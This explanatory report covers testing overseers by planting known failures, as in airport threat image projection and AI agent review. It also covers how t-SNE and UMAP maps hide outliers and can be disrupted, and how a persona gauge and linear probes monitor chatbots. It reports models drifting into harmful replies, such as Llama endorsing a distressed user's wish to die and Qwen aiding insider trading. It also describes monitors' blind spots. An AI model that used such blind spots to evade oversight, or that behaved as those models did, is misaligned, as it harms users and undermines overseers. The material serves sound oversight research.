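### Whether planting helps people find real targets

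Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets in four laboratory experiments with students. In the last experiment, 81 people searched displays of letter-like shapes for either a T or an O. Each target appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary displays. In one block, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a target.

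Participants found 68.7 percent of the ordinary targets without the planted displays and 74.4 percent with them, so they missed about a fifth fewer. False alarms stayed below 2 percent. Planting helped even when participants got no feedback on whether they had found the planted target, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making targets seem more common. Feedback may still have helped, especially with the target that the researchers planted less often.

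These experiments planted targets far more often than airports do. The extra displays raised the share containing a target from 20 to 40 percent, whereas TIP typically adds a fictional item to between 1 and 4 percent of bags. Becker and colleagues mention research in which detection improved at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that hadn't, but they give no figures. US performance data from TIP are classified.

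Chen and Howe had less success with simulated breast scans. They compared having two people check every scan with having one person check it and spend the time saved on extra scans with planted tumours. In their more realistic experiment, planting increased both hits and false alarms. People became more willing to report a tumour, but not clearly better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

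That trade might be worthwhile at an airport, where a false alarm delays a passenger by a few minutes and a missed threat could kill people. But anyone evaluating a planting scheme needs to count false alarms too. The TIP data in Buser's study didn't include a usable false-alarm rate, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score.

### What a screener's score means

The strongest evidence for TIP supports its use as a measure of performance. Buser and colleagues compared 728 screeners' scores on 1,199,838 planted images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 percent of the covert items on average, and those with higher TIP scores were more likely to catch them. A TIP score one standard deviation higher would raise a 79 percent chance of detection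 to about 85 percent.

Screeners had a higher hit rate on TIP than in the covert tests, so the TIP score was better at ranking screeners than at estimating how many real weapons they would find. TIP also tests only how well screeners read X-rays, while a covert test can include searching a bag or a person.

Luck affects individual scores because some planted images are much harder than others. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. About 100 planted images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They cite a recommended minimum of 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, and reaching it took 214 images on average. The average screener saw 345 planted images in six months.

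A screener's score has a wide margin of error even when it is based on 100 images. If a screener finds 80 of them, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 72 to 88 percent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, an earlier study, recommends pooling data, using a large and representative image library, and allowing for each image's difficulty.

Pooled scores can also show when screeners' performance declines. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study of threat image projection (TIP) data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when screeners had a high workload.

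### Artificial and familiar images

TIP software puts a weapon where there is space for it in the image, which may not be where a smuggler would hide it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 24 percent had visible artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26 percent showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34 percent of the images.

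Most of the problems were in images of trays of loose items. Screeners found a problem in 65 percent of those images, but in only 8 percent of the images of bags. Planting only in bags would therefore look more realistic, but it might teach screeners to pay less attention to trays. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend planting more often in bags but still planting some images in trays.

Editing artefacts in the planted images can inflate a screener's score by making weapons easier to find. They could also train screeners to look for signs of editing, which X-rays of real weapons would not have.

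Screeners may also learn the image library. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least 10 percent of its images each year, but the average hit rate still rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled or recognised images they had seen before, and the two effects can't be separated in the data. As more screeners approached a perfect score, differences between them became harder to measure. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six.

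Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent. This makes the score more useful for comparing screeners, but the average could then fall from 90 to 80 percent because the test is harder, even if the screeners are as good as before.

### Failures nobody thought to plant

A hit rate covers only the kinds of threat that someone chose to include in the library. In one of Becker's experiments, people searched for Ts and Os, but some saw only one of these in the planted displays. They became better at finding that target but not the other. In a similar experiment that tracked eye movements, people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen planted most often.

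Chen and Howe recount that Wolfe's group had found something similar with pictures of luggage. Putting a water bottle in 44 percent of the images as a second target did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1 percent. Frequent targets did help when they belonged to the same category as the rare one. For example, people looking for "any tool" found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. So planting test images may help screeners find a new kind of handgun, but not a threat unlike anything in the image library.

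The rarity of each type of target affects detection even when targets as a whole are fairly common. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, uses data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

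Suppose half of all real threats resemble the planted images and screeners catch 90 percent of them, while the other half are unfamiliar and screeners catch 30 percent. Screeners would score 90 percent on the planted images, but their true hit rate would be 60 percent. A manager who saw only the planted-image score would think screening was more effective than it is. Adding another thousand images of familiar weapons would make that score more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

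One alternative is to teach people to recognise harmless items. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items, then searched simulated bags effectively for threats. This training resembles the residual charts in chemical plants, which flag departures from normal operation without a list of faults. The training may prepare people for unfamiliar threats, but it can't measure how many they would miss.

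### Planting failures in the work of AI overseers

An organisation could test its overseers by hiding known failures among the AI outputs they review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies where AI agents do AI research. Testers would plant flaws throughout the agents' activity, such as code changes with a hidden security hole, and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human staff. According to *Handoff*, less than 0.01 percent of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers, so the reviewers depend heavily on what the monitors flag.

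The combined result would be more useful if testers also recorded the stage at which each flaw was missed. Suppose they plant 1,000 flaws, the monitors flag 900, and the reviewers recognise 720 of those. The system misses 280 flaws, or 28 percent. The reviewers never saw 100 of these because the monitors didn't flag them, but they looked at the other 180 and let them pass. Better monitors would help with the 100 unflagged flaws, while reducing the other 180 would require changes to the reviewers' display, training or workload.

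No published study appears to have planted known failures in the regular work of people who review AI output and measured how many they caught. The laboratory experiments on complacency used deliberate malfunctions, but with volunteers in short sessions. Recent work with planted errors has mostly tested AI reviewers. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserted flaws into the designs of machine learning experiments to test whether AI models would notice them, and used people only to check that the flaws were real and mattered. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) comes closer. It showed people an AI's deliberate misses and false alarms, but studied how they rated the AI.

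For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Threat image projection (TIP) can only add things to a bag, and a test for AI overseers that copied it too closely would have the same gap. It might test whether overseers notice an agent that ran a forbidden command, but not whether they notice one that skipped a safety check and left no mention of it.

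Human overseers would also need time before their hit rates meant much. An overseer who examines 30 agent runs a day, 3 percent of them planted failures, would take about 111 working days to see 100 of the planted ones. Ten overseers would together see 100 in just over 11 working days, which is enough to estimate the team's hit rate roughly but not to judge any individual overseer.

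## Two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data

Planted failures test whether overseers catch problems that somebody has already thought of. People often look for unfamiliar problems by browsing a map of the data. Each dot on the map is one item, such as a conversation or an image, and similar items should sit close together. The two most popular methods for drawing these maps are t-SNE, published in 2008, and UMAP, published in 2018. Their maps can give a useful overview of the kinds of item in a collection, but they can also exaggerate the gaps between groups and hide outliers, which may be what an overseer needs to find.

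### How the software places the dots

The software needs a list of numbers for each item before it can draw a map. For a conversation, a language model can supply about 1,000 numbers, and conversations on similar subjects get similar lists. Each conversation is then a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. PCA, the method behind the charts in chemical plants, can flatten that space by keeping only the two directions along which the items vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are designed instead to keep each item near its neighbours.

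t-SNE and UMAP both work in two phases, as van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich explain in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025). In the first phase, the software works out which items are neighbours in the full space. t-SNE takes each item in turn and divides a total of 100 percent among all the others, giving large shares to the closest and almost nothing to distant ones. The user sets roughly how many neighbours each item should have, and the software adjusts each item's reach to match. An isolated item gets a long reach, so it still ends up with neighbours. UMAP links each item to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and gives closer ones stronger links.

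The software then puts one dot per item on a flat page and moves the dots in many small steps. Each step pulls neighbours together and pushes apart dots that are close on the page but aren't neighbours. The process ends when further moves barely improve the match. The horizontal and vertical directions on the finished map have no meaning. Both methods involve some chance, so running either one again on the same data can produce a different map.

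### Why a flat map has to distort

Three points on a page are all the same distance apart if they form an equilateral triangle. A fourth point at that distance from the other three would have to sit above or below the page. The best flat layout for four such points is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. Someone reading that map would think two pairs of items were less alike than the rest, although all four items are equally different from one another.

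The problem grows with the number of equidistant points. For eight points, the longest distance in the best flat layout is about 2.2 times the shortest. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) found over 2.5 million such groups, of three to eight cells each, in measurements of gene activity in mouse cells. On the maps they tested, the ratio of longest to shortest distance in groups of cells rose by a factor of 4 to 200. Much of that distortion came from the mapping methods, since better flat layouts were possible.

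A two-dimensional map can't always show correctly which items are neighbours, even if, as defenders of these maps often argue, other distances don't matter. Suppose dots less than a centimetre apart count as neighbours, and an item has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. If all six dots are less than a centimetre from the central dot, at least two of them must be less than a centimetre apart. The map must therefore either show two items as neighbours when they aren't or place a real neighbour too far away.

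Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, turned this kind of argument into a general theorem. They count a map as faithful if some cutoff distance separates neighbours from non-neighbours, and they also consider looser definitions that let the two overlap. For nearly all patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions a faithful map needs grows with the logarithm of the number of items, even if the map can be drawn in a curved or otherwise unusual space. The requirement is much higher in ordinary flat space with a strict cutoff, where an older result they cite implies that nearly all patterns among 10,000 items need at least 667 dimensions.

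The theorem treats every possible pattern as equally likely, but in real data some patterns are more common than others. Some patterns fit in a plane perfectly, such as a ring of items where each is a neighbour only of the two beside it. Snoeck and colleagues found that the requirement still grows for typical patterns in which each item has only a few neighbours, and for patterns with clear clusters. But a map fails their test if it gets a single relation wrong. The theorem shows that most maps must contain errors but not how many, so measuring the size of the problem requires real data.

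### Exaggerated clusters and hidden outliers

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025), the researchers proved that a t-SNE map can't reveal how strongly the original data are clustered. The reason lies in how t-SNE divides up the 100 percent. If d is the distance from one item to another and σ is the first item's reach, the other item's share is proportional to

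exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Adding the same amount C to every squared distance multiplies all of these values by exp(−C / 2σ²). This common factor cancels when t-SNE converts the values to shares that add up to 100 percent, so the map stays the same.

Suppose items in the same group are 1 unit apart and items in different groups are 3 units apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each gives 1,001 and 1,009, which correspond to distances of 31.64 and 31.76. Items in different groups were originally three times as far apart as items in the same group, but now they are only 0.4 percent farther apart. Both datasets can still produce a map with the same two well-separated clusters.

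The proof assumes that the data can have almost as many dimensions as items, and that t-SNE runs on them directly. Many people apply PCA first, and the two maps are then no longer guaranteed to match, although the researchers still got similar-looking maps from data with very different degrees of clustering. The altered data also keep each item's neighbours in the same order, so the groups in the example are real but faint. Other mathematicians had already proved that sufficiently well-separated clusters do appear as clusters on a t-SNE map. It is harder to infer the structure of the data from the map. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by about 1 percent, and produced very different maps depending on the changes they chose.

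Outliers matter more directly for oversight. Because t-SNE gives every item some neighbours, it draws outliers towards the other dots. Bergam and colleagues proved a limit on how far away an outlier can appear on the map, however extreme it is in the data. They then tested t-SNE on 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. It mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, so scanning the edges of the map would have been a poor way to find them. A PCA map kept most of the frauds apart.

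The proofs cover only t-SNE. In the researchers' experiments, UMAP also produced similar clusters from strongly and weakly clustered data, but its response to unusual points varied more.

### False neighbours, missing neighbours and empty space

A two-dimensional map can put points close together that are far apart in the full data, called false neighbours, or separate points that are close in the full data, called missing neighbours. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit, 2017) illustrates both with maps of the Earth. On a common world map, Alaska and Russia are at opposite edges, so they are missing neighbours. If the mapmaker instead flattens the globe as though it were transparent, Washington can appear next to Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, making them false neighbours.

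Trustworthiness is a standard score for how well a map avoids false neighbours. It compares each item's k nearest dots on the map with its k nearest items in the full data. Let n be the number of items. For each false neighbour j of item i, let r(i, j) be its true rank, where rank 1 is the item closest to i in the full data. As long as k is less than half of n, the formula is

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σ (r(i, j) − k)

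where the sum covers every false neighbour of every item. A map with no false neighbours scores 1, and a large map with its dots placed at random scores about 0.5. Continuity mirrors this by adding up the missing neighbours, using their ranks on the map in place of their ranks in the full data.

A map with a high trustworthiness score can still contain many errors. For example, if a map shows 1,000 items and k = 10, each item's ten nearest dots could really be its 11th to 20th nearest items. Every neighbour on the map would then be false, but each would be only slightly too far down the ranking. The penalties for one item would be 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, and the total would be 55,000. The multiplier is 2 / 19,690,000, so trustworthiness would be about 0.994. Such a map may be fine for someone who wants to know what sort of items are in a region, but it would mislead someone looking for the closest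 match to one suspicious conversation.

Both scores can also fail to measure the gaps between dots, even though people see clusters because of those gaps. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat sheet. PCA reproduced the sheet perfectly, while t-SNE showed patterns that weren't in the data. The two maps had nearly the same trustworthiness score.

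The Gap Index divides the map into triangles with a dot at each corner and none inside. It compares each triangle's share of the total area on the map with its share when the same items are joined in the full space. If a triangle takes up 4 percent of the area on the map but only 1 percent in the full space, its score is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, which means the map has stretched it. Compressed triangles get negative scores. The software can average these scores or colour the empty regions, so that a reader can check whether the gap between two clusters is real.

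### The dispute over maps of cells

The debate over these maps has been fiercest among biologists. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, then use t-SNE and UMAP to look for cell types and follow how cells develop. Chari and Pachter argue that such maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

Researchers compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on a two-dimensional map with its 30 nearest in the full data. On average, the overlap was equivalent to fewer than 14 shared cells. The maps also did badly at ranking cell types by similarity. In one test, two methods for combining datasets had mixed the cells about equally well, but the UMAP maps made one look successful and the other unsuccessful. A biologist choosing by eye could have rejected one method without good reason.

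For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in any shape they liked while preserving some of the distances, then used it to draw maps shaped like an elephant. These maps preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They argued that the shapes on t-SNE and UMAP maps are therefore arbitrary.

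Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but disputed the conclusion. Both of the elephant measurements concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. Lause and colleagues also measured whether cells of the same type stay together. The first two rows below are Chari and Pachter's measurements, and the rest are from the reply.

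| Measurement | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant | Two-axis PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cell types | Similar to the elephant or worse | Similar to t-SNE and UMAP or better | Best |
| Spread within cell types | Similar to the elephant or worse | Similar to t-SNE and UMAP or better | Best |
| Nearby dots of the same cell type | Over 90% | Under 62% | Under 62% |
| Ten nearest dots that are true nearest neighbours | 15% to 40% | Under 5% | Under 5% |

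The last two rows account for much of the disagreement. Most of the ten dots nearest a cell on a t-SNE or UMAP map represent cells that are not among its ten nearest in the original data, as Chari and Pachter had warned. But they are nearly always cells of the same type, which is what many biologists want to know. The elephant and PCA maps were much worse at placing cells of the same type together, so Lause and colleagues have a strong case that t-SNE and UMAP maps are not arbitrary.

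The cell types in Lause and colleagues' tests came from clustering software, which is one weakness in their evidence. Chari and Pachter point out that popular packages use the same network of neighbours to find the clusters and to draw the map, so agreement between the two proves little. Lause and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated their tests on simulated cells whose types they knew. t-SNE and UMAP still separated the types, and the elephant and PCA still failed to.

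The two sides also got different results when they predicted a cell's type from its neighbours. Chari and Pachter found that predictions were consistently worse on two-dimensional maps than in spaces with more dimensions, while Lause and colleagues found that predictions from t-SNE and UMAP maps were as good as those from the full data or better. They used mostly different datasets, and Chari and Pachter used 50 neighbours for each prediction, while Lause and colleagues used ten.

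Lause and colleagues agree with Chari and Pachter that the maps distort distances, that researchers shouldn't use them for later calculations, and that any pattern on a map needs checking in the full data. They disagree about whether to start with a map. Lause and colleagues recommend maps for forming hypotheses about clusters and outliers, while Chari and Pachter prefer to choose a question first and then draw a display that answers it. For an overseer, the risk of starting with a map depends partly on whether anything else would reveal the failures it hides. Ruling out a false cluster takes an afternoon of checking, but an overseer relying on the map would have no reason to check a fraudulent record that looks ordinary.

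### How people read the maps

Many readers draw conclusions that the maps can't support. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found that researchers commonly use these maps for unsuitable tasks, such as judging distances between clusters. About 44 percent of the papers gave no reason for choosing their mapping method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that people often interpret distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve them.

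The user study *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021) asked people to circle particular clusters, such as the densest one or the one closest to a cluster marked in red. According to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE and UMAP did best for identifying clusters and less well for comparing distances or densities.

Jeon and colleagues also rate both methods as suitable for finding outliers, which seems to conflict with the fraud experiment. This may be partly because people use "outlier" in different senses. These maps can show an item on the edge of a cluster, whose label looks doubtful, more easily than an item that is far from everything.

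Published warnings don't seem to have helped much. Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use the maps and eight who study the methods. They concluded that people misuse the maps mainly because they don't understand them well, and that papers explaining the problem rarely reach or motivate those people. Some users thought choosing t-SNE or UMAP made their work "immune to criticism".

Rieck, a machine learning researcher, is more optimistic about users. Rieck's essay *Underestimating Users* draws on conversations with people who used potentially misleading colour scales. They knew the pictures might misrepresent the data, and used them to form hypotheses that they then tested. *Emblaze* (2022) reports similar behaviour from interviews with machine learning experts, who considered the maps error-prone and wrote their own code to examine the data. These accounts and the review may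 describe different people, since someone who can write code to check a map is less likely to be misled than someone who sees only the picture.

Showing readers the true distances can help more than a general warning. Heulot and colleagues tested this with 24 data analysts, after teaching them about false and missing neighbours. The analysts answered questions using a plain map and then one that changed colour as they moved the pointer. Dots turned white if they were close to the dot under the pointer in the full data, and dark blue if they were far from it.

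The hard questions involved places where the map was misleading or the clusters were hard to separate. With the plain map, the analysts did very badly when they had to decide whether two sets of dots in these places belonged to the same cluster. The lowest average in the experiment was about 5 percent, although guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. Colouring raised accuracy by 74 percentage points on the hard cluster questions and by 30 to 38 points on the hard outlier questions.

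The colours did not help people count the clusters on a whole map, probably because they had to remember what they saw from dot to dot. Answers also took two to three times as long with the colours. The analysts always used the plain map first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, but it seems unlikely to explain a gain of 74 points.

The analysts' confidence was about the same with and without the colours and had little relation to whether they were right. They knew that maps contain errors, but this did not tell them where the errors were. Heulot and colleagues trained all the analysts, however, so the experiment can't show how much the warning itself helped.

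### Drawing the same map many times

Another approach is to run the software repeatedly and show how much the results vary. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, did this with UMAP on 31 datasets, making up to 1,000 maps of each. Some datasets gave almost the same map every time, while in others the number of apparent clusters changed between runs. An analyst who saw only one map could not tell these cases apart.

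The researchers tried five ways of showing the variation. One places each dot at its median position across all the runs, another draws an ellipse around each dot to show how far it tends to move, and a third displays several maps side by side.

A pattern that appears in every run of UMAP can still be false. When the researchers ran it repeatedly on a smooth, round cloud of random points, it produced nearly identical maps with the same spurious dense and sparse areas. An analyst who repeated the run would become more confident in a pattern that wasn't in the data. Adding random noise equal to 1 or 5 percent of the data's normal variation before each run reduced the problem without much effect on the usual quality scores.

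Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, found that t-SNE could do well on those scores with the original data but draw unstable clusters when they altered the data slightly.

Nylund and colleagues did not test their displays on readers. The colouring experiment is a reason to do so, because how much colouring helped depended heavily on the question people had to answer. Ellipses might, for example, make readers more cautious about single dots without changing how many clusters they think they see.

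### Maps of AI conversations, data and model internals

Anthropic's Clio tool, introduced in 2024, groups summaries of conversations with Claude models by topic, and analysts can browse the groups on a two-dimensional map. Clio forms the groups before drawing the map, so a distorted map doesn't change which conversations are grouped together, but it could affect which groups an analyst notices or thinks are related.

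Maps can also help people clean up data. Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023) describes a model that sorted pictures of clothing into 14 types and was right only 61 percent of the time. On a map that coloured each type differently, an expert could spot a red dot among purple ones and correct its label. This is a fairly safe use of a map, because the expert looks at the picture itself before changing anything.

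Researchers also map the activations inside a model to study its mistakes. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich did this in *When One Point Is Not Enough* (2026) with a network that reads house numbers. On an ordinary UMAP map, one picture of a 1 that the network had misread as a 7 appeared only among the sevens. It was also close to the ones in the full data, but an ordinary map shows each item only once. The paper's method gives such items a dot in each neighbourhood.

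Conversations could easily cause the same problem. One that starts with chemistry homework and ends with the user asking how to poison someone resembles both homework conversations and dangerous requests. An ordinary map might put it among thousands of homework conversations, where an overseer checking the cluster of dangerous requests would not see it.

Someone could also disrupt a map on purpose. Bergam and colleagues used a language model to turn 2,225 BBC news articles into lists of 1,024 numbers, which t-SNE arranged by topic. Adding 220 specially constructed points halved the score for how well the map separated the topics. Adding 1,100 outliers instead left the topics as clear as before, because t-SNE absorbed them into the existing clusters. The researchers constructed these points directly as lists of numbers, and it might be much harder to write real conversations that disrupt a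 map in the same way.

Few studies have tested whether maps and similar displays improve people's work on AI. Stanford HAI reports on a review of 52 papers about visual tools for machine learning. Only a third of the papers measured whether using the tool changed a model's performance. The others relied on hypothetical benefits or the opinions of experts, who had often helped design the tool.

Even a measured improvement in a model would not show how many failures an overseer misses. Researchers could measure this by hiding known harmful conversations in a large collection and giving some overseers a map and others a plain search box or a random sample. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. It would need to include both clustered harmful conversations and ones unlike any others, since a map that helps overseers find the clusters could make the isolated cases harder to find.

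## A one-axis gauge of a chatbot's persona

A map shows thousands of conversations at once, but an overseer may also want to follow a single conversation as it unfolds. In January 2026 researchers introduced a gauge that reduces a language model's internal activity to one number measuring how close the model is to its usual character, a helpful assistant. Neuronpedia's public online demonstration, *Assistant Axis* (2026), shows a scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant" alongside a chat with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

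Anthropic, whose staff worked on the gauge, explains that a model learns from its training text to imitate all kinds of characters. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, to talk to users. Models can slip out of that character during a conversation, which researchers call persona drift. Some then encourage a user's delusions or thoughts of self-harm.

### From activations to a reading

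For each token a model reads or writes, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A trait such as flattery often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the more the model tends to flatter.

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activation space that correspond to character traits. To find the flattery vector, researchers have a model answer questions under instructions to flatter, then under instructions to do the opposite. The vector is the average activation for the first set of answers minus the average for the second.

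In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended this approach from single traits to whole characters. They gave a model five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Under each instruction, the model answered the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies per role. The researchers discarded replies in which the model didn't play the role and averaged the activations for the rest. They also averaged the model's activations when it behaved normally. They did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

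The Assistant Axis is the default Assistant's average minus the mean of the R roles that the model played fully:

v = a_default − (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_R) / R

The reading for a reply is the projection of its average activations, h, onto this axis:

reading = (h · v) / |v|

Here h · v means multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding the results, and |v| is the length of v. Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (5, 6) for the Assistant and (2, 2) for the roles. The axis would be (3, 4), with length 5. The gauge would read (3 × 5 + 4 × 6) / 5 = 7.8 for the Assistant's average and 2.8 for the roles' average. For a reply with activations of (4, 3), it would read 4.8, somewhat closer to the roles.

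Lu and colleagues also ran PCA on the roles, without any information about which character was the Assistant. In all three models, the first axis ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and it pointed in a broadly similar direction to the Assistant Axis. So the gauge follows the largest difference between the roles.

The direction also affects what models do. When the researchers stopped the activations from falling below a typical Assistant reading, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60 percent fewer harmful replies to prompts that told them to play a harmful character. Their scores on ability tests hardly changed.

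### What moves the reading

To see when models drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Readings stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI itself. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama, and the reading slowly fell as Llama described their relationship as special. Llama eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Someone watching the gauge might have had a warning before that reply.

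The reading depended mainly on what the user had just written. The latest message alone predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10 percent of the variation in the change from one reply to the next. A low reading may therefore partly reflect the subject of the conversation.

Some of those subjects are harmless. Requests to write in a particular author's voice also lowered the reading. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses a similar axis only for measurement, reports that internal features that steer a model into storytelling move it in the same direction as role-play. A novelist asking for help with a ghost story could set off a false alarm.

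The reassuring result for coding comes from short, simulated chats. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, tested 23 models on a real coding session of 1,242 turns. They copied the session at several points and asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. Another AI scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it fitted the usual assistant manner. For 17 of the models, the average score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after meaningless text of the same length.

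A typical change was from denying any preferences to choosing Python, which poses little danger. Still, Ding and colleagues' result shows that coding sessions can alter a model's manner more than the simulated chats suggested. They scored answers rather than activations, so their result doesn't show whether the change would have appeared on the Assistant Axis.

### Predicting harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether a low reading predicts harm. They gave a model one of the 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question and recorded the reading. They then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They tried 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 such openings.

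The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often harmful replies tended to follow, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Squared, these correlations mean that the reading accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in the rate of harmful replies. Predicting that rate from the reading would give a typical error only 8 to 15 percent smaller than guessing the average every time.

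The characters "angel" and "demon" lie at similar distances from the Assistant, but models playing a demon gave more harmful replies. The two-number example shows how this can happen. Activations of (4, 3) and (0, 6) both give a reading of 4.8 because they differ only in a direction the gauge doesn't measure.

High readings were more informative than low ones, because models very rarely gave harmful replies when the reading was near the Assistant end, while lower readings went with both harmless and harmful behaviour. But the openings differed mainly in the role they assigned, so the experiment provides little evidence about harm that involves no change of character. For example, a model that recommends the wrong dose of a drug might still get a high reading.

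A drifted model's reading can return to normal before its behavior does. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen played a broker who helped with insider trading, and the reading dropped. A series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back into the Assistant range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs. It had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests, so this was an improvement, but an overseer who relaxed when the reading recovered would have done so too early.

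### The variation outside the axis

One axis describes only part of the variation between characters. Lu and colleagues needed 4 PCA components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama to account for 70 percent of that variation. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran roughly from collective characters, such as a swarm or a hive, to individual ones, such as a teenager.

A chatbot's character is only part of what its activations represent. Across 18,777 ordinary chatbot replies, the persona components together explained 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

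These percentages don't measure how many failures the gauge would miss. A gauge of character doesn't need to register whether a reply is about cooking or tax. But a failure could lie in what the gauge discards, as with the two thermometers in the chemical plant.

A chemical engineer might add a second gauge for the residual. That would be harder for a chatbot, because even in ordinary replies 66 to 81 percent of the variance lies outside the persona components. A simple measure of the residual's size would probably change whenever the user changed the subject.

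### Why fewer numbers can work better

Discarding most of the activations can also make a monitor more reliable. Many AI monitors are linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples, and flag any reply whose sum is too high. Probes often work well on data like their training data but badly on other data.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested probes that take only three numbers as input. To get these numbers for deception, they had a model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged each character's activations, ran PCA on the averages and kept the top three components. They did the same for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using flattering and critical characters. They then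 trained probes on one dataset at a time and tested them on others, using five datasets for each behavior.

For most pairs of datasets, probes that used the three persona components transferred better than probes that used all the activations. The largest gains came where the ordinary probes had transferred badly.

Suppose, for example, that one number measures deception and another measures how much a reply is about cars. In the training data, the deceptive replies all come from car dealers and have the values (1, 3), while the honest replies are about gardening and have the values (0, 0). A probe that uses the difference between the two groups as its weights scores each reply as 1 × deception + 3 × cars. The deceptive replies score 10 and the honest ones 0, so the probe flags anything above 5.

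| New reply | Deception | Cars | Score with both numbers (flag above 5) | Score with deception only (flag above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, about cars | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Deceptive, about loans | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probe with only one number gets both new replies right, while the probe with both numbers gets them wrong. Persona components tend to leave out subjects such as cars because every character answers the same questions, so the subject largely cancels out when PCA extracts the differences between characters.

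The drawback is that a probe can no longer use a clue that happens to help. If every new dataset also contained dishonest car dealers, the number for cars would be useful. Mahadik and Skapars found that some probes got worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. They tested only two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the benefit may differ in larger ones.

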